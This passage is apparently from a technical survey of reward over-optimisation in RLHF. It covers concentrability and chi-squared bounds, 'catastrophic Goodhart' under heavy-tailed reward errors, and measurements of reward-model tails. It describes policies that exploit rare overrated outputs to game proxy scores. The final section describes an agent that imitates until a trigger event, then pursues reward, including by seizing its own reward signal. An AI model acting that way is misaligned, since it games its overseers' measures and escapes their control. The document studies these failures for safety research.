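Suppose the exploits have a total base probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores them 2 points too high and everything else correctly. The mean squared error on base samples is 4 × 0.000001, or 0.000004. As calculated earlier, a policy one nat from the base model can give the exploits 9.5% of its probability, a density ratio of 95,000. They then contribute 0.095 × 95,000, or about 9,000, to C, which is nearly all of it. The bound is √(0.000004 × 9,000), or 0.19. The policy's actual average error is 0.095 × 2, which is also 0.19.

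The policy meets the bound almost exactly because its density ratio is nearly proportional to the error, and Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when the two are proportional. The policy has raised the probability of only the outputs that are scored wrongly, and has cut the probability of every other output by a tenth. A policy with the same C that instead raised the probability of a set of correctly scored outputs would have almost no error.

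A held-out test set would be unlikely to expose the problem, because fresh outputs from the base model would probably include no exploits. Ordinary overfitting, by contrast, shows up on fresh samples of the same kind. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish over-optimisation from overfitting for a related reason. When the labelled data omit some of the alternatives available to the policy, its developers can't evaluate what happens if the policy chooses them.

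### Why a small KL divergence can hide poor coverage

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's outputs, while C averages the ratio itself. A density ratio of 95,000 contributes 11.5 to the first average and 95,000 to the second, each weighted by how often the policy writes such outputs. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, C is never below exp(KL). Good coverage, meaning a small C, therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but the converse is false. If a policy's KL divergence from the base model is one nat, its C is at least about 2.7 and has no upper limit when outputs can be arbitrarily rare under the base model.

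In the following table, the KL divergence stays at one nat and the exploits' excess score stays at 2 points, while the exploits become rarer. The third column gives the root mean squared error on base samples, in the same units as the score.

| Exploits' base probability | Largest share at one nat | Root-mean-square error on base samples | C | Average error under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
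| 1 in a thousand | 22% | 0.06 | 50 | 0.44 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.002 | 9,000 | 0.19 |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.00006 | 3.5 million | 0.12 |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 0.000002 | 1.8 billion | 0.09 |

From the first row to the last, the error a developer could measure on base samples falls by a factor of more than 30,000, while the error under the policy falls by a factor of about five.

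Best-of-n can have good coverage at the same KL divergence. Best-of-6 also stays within one nat of the base model, and its C is at most n²/(2n − 1), or 3.3. In the one-in-a-million case, the bound on its average error is 0.004 points, compared with 0.19 for the policy that uses its nat of divergence to produce exploits.

Coverage also deteriorates while the KL divergence is still small. In the earlier table of tilted policies, where exploits have a 2-point advantage, the divergence at β = 0.25 is 0.02 nats and C is already about 10. At β = 0.20, the divergence is only 0.19 nats, but C is 465.

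The quantity C is closely related to chi-squared divergence, the base model's average of (density ratio − 1)²:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(y) ( π(y)/π0(y) − 1 )² = C − 1.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues define chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, so in their notation C equals 1 plus twice the divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses chi-squared divergence to measure how well the base model covers the exponentially tilted policy.

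Chi-squared divergence also gives a slightly better bound. Adding a constant to every score has no effect on the optimal policy, but it changes E_π0[X²]. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the density ratio minus 1 and to the error minus its base average removes the constant:

|E_π[X] − E_π0[X]| ≤ √( Var_π0(X) × χ²(π‖π0) ).

A limit on chi-squared divergence thus limits how large the score's error can be on the policy's outputs, given its error on samples from the base model. The main argument for penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence is that a limit on KL divergence does not bound this error.

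Some theoretical work closes the gap by assumption. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) replaces "global coverage", a condition on every possible policy, with "local coverage", which applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the base model, on the grounds that KL-penalised training keeps the policy within that limit anyway. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) makes a similar assumption for policies within a KL budget. The local condition is weaker, as claimed, but a KL budget doesn't guarantee that it holds. For a set of outputs with a base probability of one in a million, the worst C is a million over all policies and still about 9,000 over policies within one nat of the base model.

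### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

Reinforcement learning theorists also call C the concentrability coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use it to distinguish two kinds of guarantee, which differ in which policies must be well covered.

Suppose that a training method simply picks the policy π̂ with the highest average U from the set of policies that it can produce. Let π° be some other policy in that set, one that the developers would be content to match. Since π̂ scored at least as high as π° on U, and V = U − X, the average true score of π̂ can fall short of that of π° by at most

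E_π̂[X] − E_π°[X].

The coverage bound applies to each term. The term for π° depends on the coverage of a policy that the developers chose as a benchmark, which may well be good. The other depends on the coverage of π̂, which was selected for its proxy score and so could be any policy in the set. A guarantee for such a method has to use the largest C among all the policies that training might return, which is known as all-policy concentrability. If one of those policies produces only the one-in-a-million exploits, the largest C is a million.

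Under single-policy concentrability, the guarantee depends only on the coverage of π°, whichever π° one picks. The method therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the base samples cover well, and it is never much worse than the base model itself, for which C is 1. Methods usually achieve this through pessimism, which means lowering a policy's score according to how uncertain the score is. The number of labelled comparisons required grows in proportion to C, so a C of a million requires 500,000 times as much data as a C of 2.

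Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a small example to show that the KL penalty does not provide single-policy guarantees. In the example, the base model has four possible outputs. It produces a safe one, with a true score of 0.5, half the time and a worthless one nearly half the time. The other two each have a base probability of one in 2,000. One has a true score of 1 and the other 0, and the reward model has to learn which is which from 1,000 labelled comparisons.

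There is about a 14% chance that neither rare output appears in any of the comparisons, in which case the data fit both possibilities equally well. If the reward model then learns the wrong one, half of the optimal policy's outputs at β = 0.072 are the overrated rare output. At β = 0.05, the share is 96% and the average true score is 0.02. Yet a policy that always writes the safe output would score 0.5, and its C is only 2.

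A larger β prevents this. At β = 0.15, the average true score recovers to 0.47. But a larger β also limits how much the policy improves where the reward model is right. The full version of the example adds a second prompt where this matters. There, every sufficiently large β leaves a shortfall that shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons.

In general, no method can overcome poor coverage of the benchmark policy. Huang, Block and colleagues consider every method that can sample from the base model and see each sample's base probability and proxy score. For any such method, and any C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, they construct a true score, a proxy and a benchmark policy with coverage no worse than C. In this construction, the method's average true score is at least a quarter of √(E_π0[X²] × C) below the benchmark's. Pessimism can protect a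 policy from exploits, but it can't identify which badly covered outputs are excellent.

### Scores that stay accurate on rare outputs

These bounds all concern the worst case, and actual reward models may do much better. C is at least exp(KL), so it was at least 1.2 million for OpenAI's larger summariser, which was 14 nats from its base model. If the reward model had a root-mean-square error of half a point on base samples, the bound would allow an average error of around 550 points. Yet labellers strongly preferred the summariser's output to the base model's. This is a somewhat unfair test of the bound, because the reward model had also been trained on summaries from earlier policies, but a bound that allows an error of hundreds of points is still little help in predicting what will happen.

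Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on average squared error may be conservative. This is because C treats every output as unrelated to every other, whereas a reward model doesn't learn a separate score for each text. What it learns from common texts carries over to rare ones.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a definition of concentrability that allows for this, and *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* includes a similar one. For each score that the reward model could represent, the definition divides the average error under the policy, relative to a baseline policy, by the root-mean-square error on the data. Concentrability is the largest of these ratios. It is large only if some score could fit the data well and still be wrong on the policy's outputs.

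Suppose every candidate score is a multiple of one feature, such as the share of positive words in a text, and the true score is one of the candidates. Each candidate's error is then also a multiple of that feature. If the policy's texts have twice the share of positive words found in base samples, the average error under the policy is at most twice the root-mean-square error on those samples. This holds however improbable the texts are, so C could be in the billions without raising this bound.

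*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a related argument for training a separate reward model, which is that the amount of data required depends on the complexity of the reward, not of the language model. For simple qualities such as sentiment or politeness, even small models give accurate scores. The paper also cites training runs that moved more than 25 nats from their starting point, which implies a C of at least 72 billion. It therefore recommends collecting new labels during training instead of relying on generalisation alone, so that the original data need not cover everything.

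One reason to limit trust in generalisation is that the true score may not be among the candidates. In the word-count example above, the reward model could represent only straight lines, and its error at 100 words was more than 700 times its root-mean-square error on the labelled answers. Sentiment may be easy to learn, but the designers of the "easily easily easily!" policy wanted more than sentiment.

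Optimisation also doesn't sample rare outputs at random. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of rare output, each with a base probability of one in a billion. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them at the same level as ordinary outputs, and overrates the remaining kind by 2 points. In a test on randomly chosen rare outputs, the score would be right 99.9% of the time. Yet at β = 0.09, the overrated kind makes up 82% of the optimal policy's outputs.

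## When the score's errors have heavy tails

In the examples so far, the proxy overrated exploits by a fixed amount, usually 2 points. If rarer outputs can have larger errors, the outcome depends on whether the errors grow faster than the penalty for rarity. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors grow faster, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The true score of such a policy may be no better than the base model's.

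The errors must be heavy-tailed. Let F̄(t) be the probability that a base-model output scores above t. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0, e^(at) F̄(t) grows without limit as t increases, so that F̄ falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws such as F̄(t) = t^−3 are heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal distribution. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

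### A large gain for almost no divergence

Shift the scores so that the base model's average is zero, and choose a threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. Now construct a policy that produces outputs scoring above t with total probability c/t. Above the threshold, and likewise below it, outputs keep the proportions they had under the base model. The gain in average score is

(c/t − F̄(t)) × (average score above t − average score at or below t).

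The average score above the threshold exceeds t, and the average below it is at most zero, so the gain is at least c − t F̄(t). The base model's average score is finite, so t F̄(t) tends to zero as t grows, and for large thresholds the gain is at least c or arbitrarily close to it.

The earlier formula for raising a set's share, with α = c/t and p = F̄(t), shows that the KL divergence is at most (c/t) log(1/F̄(t)) plus a term that vanishes as t grows. If the tail is heavy, then for any a > 0, F̄(t) exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then log(1/F̄(t)) is less than at, so the main term is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain does not.

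Suppose the scores follow a Pareto distribution, with F̄(t) = t^−3 for scores above 1. Its standard deviation is 0.87, so ordinary scores are no more spread out than under a standard normal distribution. The average score above t is 1.5t, so the gain is about 1.5c.

| Threshold t | c | Policy's share above t | Gain in proxy score | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain at that KL if scores were standard normal |
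|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 0.26 |

Between the first row and the second, the KL divergence falls by a factor of about 60, but the policy's average density ratio C rises from about 100,000 to 10 million. (A chi-squared penalty would therefore register the change, and it does limit the gain when the score's variance is finite, as it is here.)

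An exponential tail is the borderline case. If F̄(t) = e^−t, then log(1/F̄(t)) = t, and moving a share c/t of the probability beyond the threshold t adds about c nats of KL divergence for any t. With a normal tail, the same move adds about ct/2 nats, so the KL divergence needed for the same gain grows with t.

With a heavy tail, no value of β prevents the problem. At β = 1,000, the policy in the last row would incur a penalty of about 34 points for a gain of 1,500, and a higher threshold would make the trade-off more favourable. As mentioned earlier, Z is infinite in this case and no optimal policy exists.

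### Why the true score barely moves

A small KL divergence does restrict the average of anything light-tailed. For any policy and any β > 0, the derivation of the tilted optimum gives

E_π[V] ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + β log E_π0[exp(V/β)].

Here β is free, so we can choose it to minimise the bound. If V is standard normal under the base model, the last term is 1/(2β), and this choice gives E_π[V] ≤ √(2 KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same square-root bound for any score whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

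The policies in the table could therefore raise the true score V by at most 0.55, 0.07 and 0.26 points if V is standard normal, whatever its relationship to the error. Applying the same bound to −V limits how far V can fall, provided its lower tail is light too. If V is heavy-tailed, a small divergence does not guarantee a limit on how far V can rise or fall.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though the term means only that optimisation achieves nothing. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online discussion of the idea, explains the term by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill completely but doesn't become much worse than random at it.

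The construction treats a policy as a distribution over whole texts, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues show that the result still holds for such a model, because the score depends only on the finished text. The policy can give each possible next token its probability under the reweighted distribution over texts, given the text so far. Multiplying these token probabilities recovers that distribution exactly. The divergence over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so choosing token by token does not increase it. It is less clear whether a real network could represent such a policy, since it would have to estimate from the first words onward which beginnings might still lead to an enormous score.

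### Errors independent of the true score

Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of the true score. The tilt's two factors, exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), then average separately under the base model, and the one involving X cancels:

E_π*[V] = E_π0[V exp(V/β)] / E_π0[exp(V/β)].

This is the average true score that would result from optimising V directly at the same β. With the variances used earlier, 0.8 for V and 0.2 for X, optimising either the proxy or V at β = 0.5 raises the average true score by 1.6. The noise only makes the policy diverge further from the base model, by 2 nats instead of 1.6. If the divergence were capped at 2 nats, the noise would reduce the gain, because optimising V directly could then raise the average true score by 1.79.

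In the one-in-a-million example, then, the exploits do harm only if they are worse than ordinary outputs. If their true scores had the same distribution as those of ordinary outputs, a policy that wrote almost nothing but exploits would lose no quality.

Kwa and colleagues state a stronger theorem: if V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true score at the optimum goes to infinity as β approaches zero. Their theorem omits the assumption that V and X are independent, though they note in their discussion that it is needed, and their proof assumes the limit it is meant to prove. When both tails fall faster than every exponential, the factorisation gives a short proof. An optimum then exists for every β, and tilting the distribution of V by exp(V/β) raises its average without limit as β approaches zero.

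The theorem fails for exponential tails, which also count as light. Suppose the true score V is standard normal and the error X is independent of it, with P(X > t) = e^−t. The average of exp(X/β) is finite only when β > 1, so there is no optimal policy for β ≤ 1 and no limit as β approaches 0. At β = 1.01, the average error is 101 and the average true score is 0.99. As β falls towards 1, the average error grows without bound while the average true score stays below 1.

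### Selecting outputs with a high score

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler optimisation method that discards every output with a proxy score below t and then raises t. They again assume that the true score V and the error X are independent. An output with true score v is kept if its error is at least t − v, so the result depends on how much a higher true score increases the chance of being kept.

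An output with V = 2 is more likely to pass the threshold t than one with V = 0, but how much more likely depends on the tail of X. If X is standard normal and t is 10, it is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If X has the exponential tail e^−t, it is 7.4 times as likely at any high threshold. If X has the tail t^−3 and t is 1,000, it is only 0.6% more likely, so selection hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

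The survivors' expected true score provably rises without limit if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero and V has no upper limit. It provably returns to the base model's average if X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and its tail outweighs V's by a factor that grows faster than t.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several such cases, in which outputs pass if their proxy score exceeds a threshold. When the true score is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected true score of the outputs that pass rises with the threshold and then stays level. With a power-law error, it rises and then falls back to its starting value. During the fall, the worse outputs among those that pass have higher proxy scores on average. For an error with tail t^−3, passing outputs with true score v have an average proxy score of 1.5t − 0.5v at threshold t. This average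 is higher for worse outputs because they need a larger error to pass, and large power-law errors overshoot the threshold by more.

The harm may appear only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the true score and the error both follow power laws. The error has a much heavier tail, but its standard deviation is only 1/256 of the true score's. The proxy ranks the selected candidates in reverse only when selection keeps about one in four million. If the true score has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the top candidates, because the highest proxy scores then mostly reflect high true scores.

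Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with synthetic scores for n up to 65,536, averaging over 100 trials. They set the true score's standard deviation to twice the error's whenever the error's was finite. With normal errors, the true score of the selected sample kept rising as n grew. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases, and peaked near the top of the range in the sixth. With Lévy errors, whose tail is so heavy that they have no finite average, selection never produced a significant gain in true score.

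Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. They show that if the scores have tails no heavier than exp(−t^θ), up to a change of scale, the average proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). This bound rules out the explosion in proxy score that a KL budget allows, but it does not stop the true score from falling. When θ is below 1, the tail can still be heavy, and strong selection can still undo any improvement that weaker selection achieved.

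Best-of-n can also produce the explosion when it is used only occasionally. Suppose a policy uses best-of-n for a share s of its outputs and the base model for the rest. Its divergence is at most s log n. If θ = 1/2, the best of n scores grows like (log n)², so the policy gains about s(log n)². If s is 1/(log n)^1.5, the divergence goes to zero as n grows, while the gain goes to infinity. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result about selecting the largest of n random variables, in which the selected value grows without limit while the information used to select it stays bounded.

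### Errors that depend on the true score

Independence is a convenient assumption, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, they assumed it in order to isolate the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and show that even independent noise can undo optimisation. Earlier work had already covered conflicting goals.

If the error is not independent of the true score V, a light-tailed error that averages zero at every value of V is not enough to make the expected true score rise without limit as the proxy threshold rises. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error meets both conditions, but the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from outputs of middling quality, because only those have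 errors. As the threshold rises, the expected true score of the outputs above it approaches 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling outputs selection favours those with V nearest to 1.) With independent normal errors, the expected true score would have risen without limit.

The KL-penalised optimum has the same weakness. At β = 0.5, optimising V directly would raise the average of V to 2, while optimising this proxy raises it to only about 0.49.

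If the error depends on the true score, selecting for a higher proxy score can make the true score worse, not just stop improving it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true score, but a slightly heavier tail for worse outputs. Raising the selection threshold eventually selects the outputs whose error has the heaviest tail, and the expected true score goes to minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance would not reveal the problem, even if done separately at each true score.

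Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, examine two kinds of dependence. One is the jointly normal case discussed earlier, in which selection keeps raising the true score if that score has the larger variance. They add that the true score's correlation with the proxy among the selected outputs still goes to zero, which they call benign.

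The paper's other example has a power-law error that tends to be large when the true score, which can't go below zero and averages 1, is small. Selecting for a high proxy score drives the true score to zero. If the error's tail is t^−3, the expected true score of outputs with a proxy above 100 is about one in a million. With the lighter tail t^−4, it is about one in 100 million. The lighter tail makes the result worse because, in this example, a lighter-tailed error reaches 100 only when the true score is even closer to zero. The general rule that lighter tails are safer therefore depends on how the error and the true score are related.

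Gao and colleagues measured a fall in true score, which light-tailed errors should not cause if they are independent of the true score. Dependence between the two is also the most likely explanation for this fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors tend to have features that lower the true score. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors instead, but the one-in-a-million exploits show that heavy tails are not needed to explain the result.

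### Measuring the tails of reward models

To find out whether real scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models in 2024: Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts of at most 133 tokens, each of which began with five random tokens and was continued by Llama 7B-chat.

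They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions on quantile plots, which form a straight line if the data fit the distribution. They also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the highest scores by a cut-off and averages the logarithms of the results. If the probability of a score above t follows a power law t^−k, the estimate stays near 1/k as the cut-off varies.

The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on the Llama texts did too, and their Hill estimator did not stabilise. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the exponential plot had an outlier. The Hill estimator was about 0.20 at the highest scores but fluctuated at lower ones, whereas a stable value of 0.20 would have indicated a tail of t^−5. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because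 a chat model is a more realistic base model than a random token generator.

These results are some evidence against a power law among ordinary outputs, but they can't exclude a heavy tail that begins further out. Suppose that one output in a million draws its score from the Pareto distribution above and the rest have normally distributed scores. There is a 98% chance that 16,000 samples would include none of the Pareto scores, so every plot would look normal even though the distribution is heavy-tailed. Moving 1% of the policy's outputs beyond a score of 1,000 would still gain about 15 points, and the divergence would only about double, from 0.15 to 0.29 nats, although the tail is a million times rarer.

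Kwa and colleagues also searched beyond ordinary samples with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which alters tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found for Starling scored 2.2377 and had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model. The paper gives the gain as 0.0257 points, which fits a base reward of −0.3329, but its formula uses +0.3329, which would give 0.019. Either way, the gain would exceed the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.002. To gain one point per nat, the sequence would need to score more than 1,300 points above the base average. However, the search ignored probability under Llama, so it may have missed exploits that score lower but are much more probable.

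Later measurements mostly agree that scores look light-tailed. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal, with occasional low outliers, which optimising for high scores would not favour. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the top 20% of scores from a Skywork reward model fitted a normal tail in nine further examples from mathematics problems, even though the rest of the distribution was irregular. But a fit to the top fifth of scores may not hold for scores as rare as one in a million.

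*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, or check whether its shape stayed stable. Doing so would strengthen the evidence but would not settle whether the tail is heavy. The shape parameter is positive for power laws, but its limiting value is zero for both the light-tailed normal distribution and the heavy-tailed lognormal.

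A light-tailed score also need not have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a heavy-tailed true score and a heavy-tailed error to cancel out, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a plausible way for this to happen. Suppose that a few outputs would be disastrous and the proxy gives them ordinary scores. Their true scores are extremely low, so their errors are extremely high, but the proxy's distribution shows no heavy tail, and measuring the tails of U would not reveal the problem. Optimising the proxy would not favour these outputs, but even a slight increase in their probability could lower the average true score considerably.

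### From the theorem to a trained policy

A model with a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and strictly speaking can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The maximum does restore a guarantee, because if scores differ by at most R points, a policy within D nats of the base model can gain at most R√(D/2). But this guarantee is useful only if R is small. For R = 1,000,000 and D = 0.0024, the limit is about 35,000 points, and cutting off the Pareto distribution at a million would hardly change the first two rows of the table.

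"Heavy-tailed" can also have a different meaning for bounded scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − score), where scores lie between 0 and 1. This measures how quickly scores become rare as they approach 1, and a heavy tail in that sense does not allow catastrophic Goodhart.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that policies with a high proxy score and a tiny divergence exist. Many other policies also score well. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the proxy score and the divergence, in which case the true score might rise too. Once a policy has gained 1,500 points, cutting a penalty of a fraction of a point barely improves the objective.

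They are more worried about a KL budget, because improving quality and exploiting the proxy's errors then both draw on the same limited number of nats. With the Pareto distribution, using 0.01 nats to make outputs that score above a million more likely raises the average proxy score by about 460 points. Using the same amount to improve a standard normal true score would raise its average by at most 0.14. The same concern applies to an objective that applies a function with an upper bound to the average proxy score before subtracting the penalty. Near that bound, the objective can improve only through lower divergence, and the policy returns to the base model's quality.

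Training may also never find the exploits, because a policy learns from the outputs it samples. Outputs above 1,000 on the Pareto distribution occur once in a billion draws from the base model, so a run of a few million samples would probably contain none unless the policy had already moved towards them. If one did appear, a score a thousand points above the others would be easy to notice in the training records. Reading the finished policy's outputs would be less effective, because exploits can still be rare. In the table's second row, only one output in 10,000 is an exploit, so someone who read 300 outputs would find none 97% of the time.

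Kwa and colleagues tested whether training could find a heavy-tailed error in a proxy score. They treated a reward model's output as the true score and formed the proxy by adding an error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B on the proxy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using a KL penalty that adjusted automatically to target a fixed divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later its completions were full of them, and the proxy score passed a billion. The exploit was easy to find because each extra "the" raised the proxy score. The resulting policy also differed from those in the theorem, which write normally almost all the time.

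Zhang and colleagues changed the tail of the proxy score's distribution without changing how the proxy ranked outputs. They raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a KL penalty with β = 1. As the policy diverged from the base model, the proxy score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tail. An 8th power turns a score of 2 into 256, so with β fixed at 1, the penalty also became much weaker relative to the differences between high scores.

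In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the resulting scores was heavier than a normal distribution's, which shows that optimisation can find extreme scores that ordinary text doesn't reveal. But the experiment didn't measure the tail under the base model, and a tail can be heavier than normal without being heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

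Kwa and colleagues worry more about scores taken from the outside world. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent rewarded by its profits would have a heavy-tailed score. The true score may then be heavy-tailed as well as the error, and clipping the score would remove the agent's incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

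## When the base model only imitates the people it learned from

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the base model, but designers usually place their trust in the people whose behaviour the base model learned to predict. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to the base model while doing things those people would never do. The argument applies to scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't depend on heavy tails. It applies even to a base model that learns from its data as well as any predictor could.

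### Close to the imitation, far from the demonstrator

We call the people the base model learned from the demonstrator, and write τ for the distribution of what they would do. Unlike distance on a map, KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy close to the base model may not be close to the demonstrator, even if the base model is.

The paper's counterexample has two actions, and the demonstrator τ never takes the second. Suppose the base model π0 gives the second action a probability of 1%, and the policy π copies the base model exactly. Then KL(π‖π0) is zero, and KL(τ‖π0) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes the second action and the demonstrator never does. It would still be infinite if the 1% were replaced by any smaller probability above zero.

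Ordinary training leaves such errors in place. Training a base model to predict the demonstrator reduces KL(τ‖π0), which is an average over the demonstrator's actions, so giving 1% probability to an action the demonstrator never takes adds only 0.01 nats to this divergence. The KL penalty averages over the policy's actions instead, so a policy that always takes that action diverges from the base model by only 4.6 nats.

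### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

More data won't necessarily make such actions so improbable that the KL penalty prevents them. Cohen and colleagues prove that in a situation the data don't cover, even an ideal imitator must give simple behaviours a meaningful probability.

"Simple" here means having a short description. An object's description length, K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have a short description, while a record of a million coin flips usually needs about a million bits. Solomonoff induction uses this idea to make predictions. It considers every program that could be generating the data and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. No computer can run the method exactly, but theorists use it as a model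 of careful, open-minded prediction.

Suppose that the base model predicts the demonstrator in this way, and let E be an event that has never happened before. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator. Now write a second program that makes the same predictions until E occurs, and from then on searches for a policy with an expected score above v and follows it. The second program is longer by at most

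Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits.

The first two terms are the lengths of a program that computes the score and one that recognises the event. The third, explained below, determines when the search stops. The constant d covers the search and a few conditional statements.

The second program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Until E occurs, both give every action the same probability, so no amount of data changes that ratio. The same is true of every program that might describe the demonstrator, so when E occurs, the altered versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The base model then gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the score-seeking policy gives it. Hence

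KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ bits.

The bound does not depend on what the demonstrator would do after E. Even if the demonstrator were certain to behave well, the data would contain no example of it doing so after E. The base model may predict that good behaviour is by far the most likely outcome, but the optimiser can still favour bad behaviour as long as the base model gives it some probability.

The theorem as stated in the paper divides Δ by log 2, which is the wrong conversion if the divergence is in nats. The proof gives a bound of Δ bits, and one bit is log 2, or about 0.69, nats, so Δ should be multiplied by log 2. For Δ = 20, multiplying gives a bound of 13.9 nats, while dividing gives 28.9. The printed bound is still true, but it is about twice as large as it needs to be.

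Twenty bits correspond to a probability of about one in a million, so the policy would be as rare under the base model as the exploits in the earlier examples. An imitator sampled on its own would seldom act on such an improbable hypothesis. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that advanced imitation of humans would threaten extinction. The theorem applies when an optimiser is placed on top of the imitator, because the optimiser can find the improbable behaviour and make it common.

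### How much the bound allows

Whether a near-maximal score is harmful depends on the score. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could take control of its own reward signal and fix it at the maximum. A very short program can compute a score that only adds up rewards, so K(U) would be small.

The third term is harder to interpret. The search stops when it reaches a number u, which equals v multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. We can choose v so that u is a round number. If the history's probability is near 2^−1,000,000, specifying the exponent takes about 20 bits, and a few more bits bring v close to the best achievable value. If the history were a thousand times longer and the world equally unpredictable, specifying u could take about 10 more bits.

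The paper also describes d as small, but it could be large compared with the KL divergence of a real fine-tuned model. OpenAI's larger summariser finished 14 nats from its base model, which is about 20 bits, or less than three characters of text at eight bits each. A program of 100 characters takes 800 bits, or 555 nats. A program that searches over policies would therefore exceed the divergence of one short summary, unless the programming language had most of the search built in.

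But the bound covers everything the agent does after E. If an agent's lifetime budget averages 14 nats per reply over 40 replies, it has 560 nats in total. It can imitate the base model without using any of the budget until E occurs, then use all of it to switch.

### Why more data helps so slowly

As data accumulate, more events have already occurred, so the simplest event that has not yet occurred needs a longer description. This raises K(E) and the KL budget that might be safe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that K(E) grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

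The proof uses events of the form "the time is now step T". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future step that is simple to describe. The result ignores the fact that this step may come long after the agent's lifetime, but nearer events give almost the same answer. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2^20, and after a trillion it is 2^40. Describing 40 takes about one bit more than describing 20, so a million times more data would add about 0.7 nats to this part of the bound.

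In practice, the trigger would more likely be an event in the world than a step number. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

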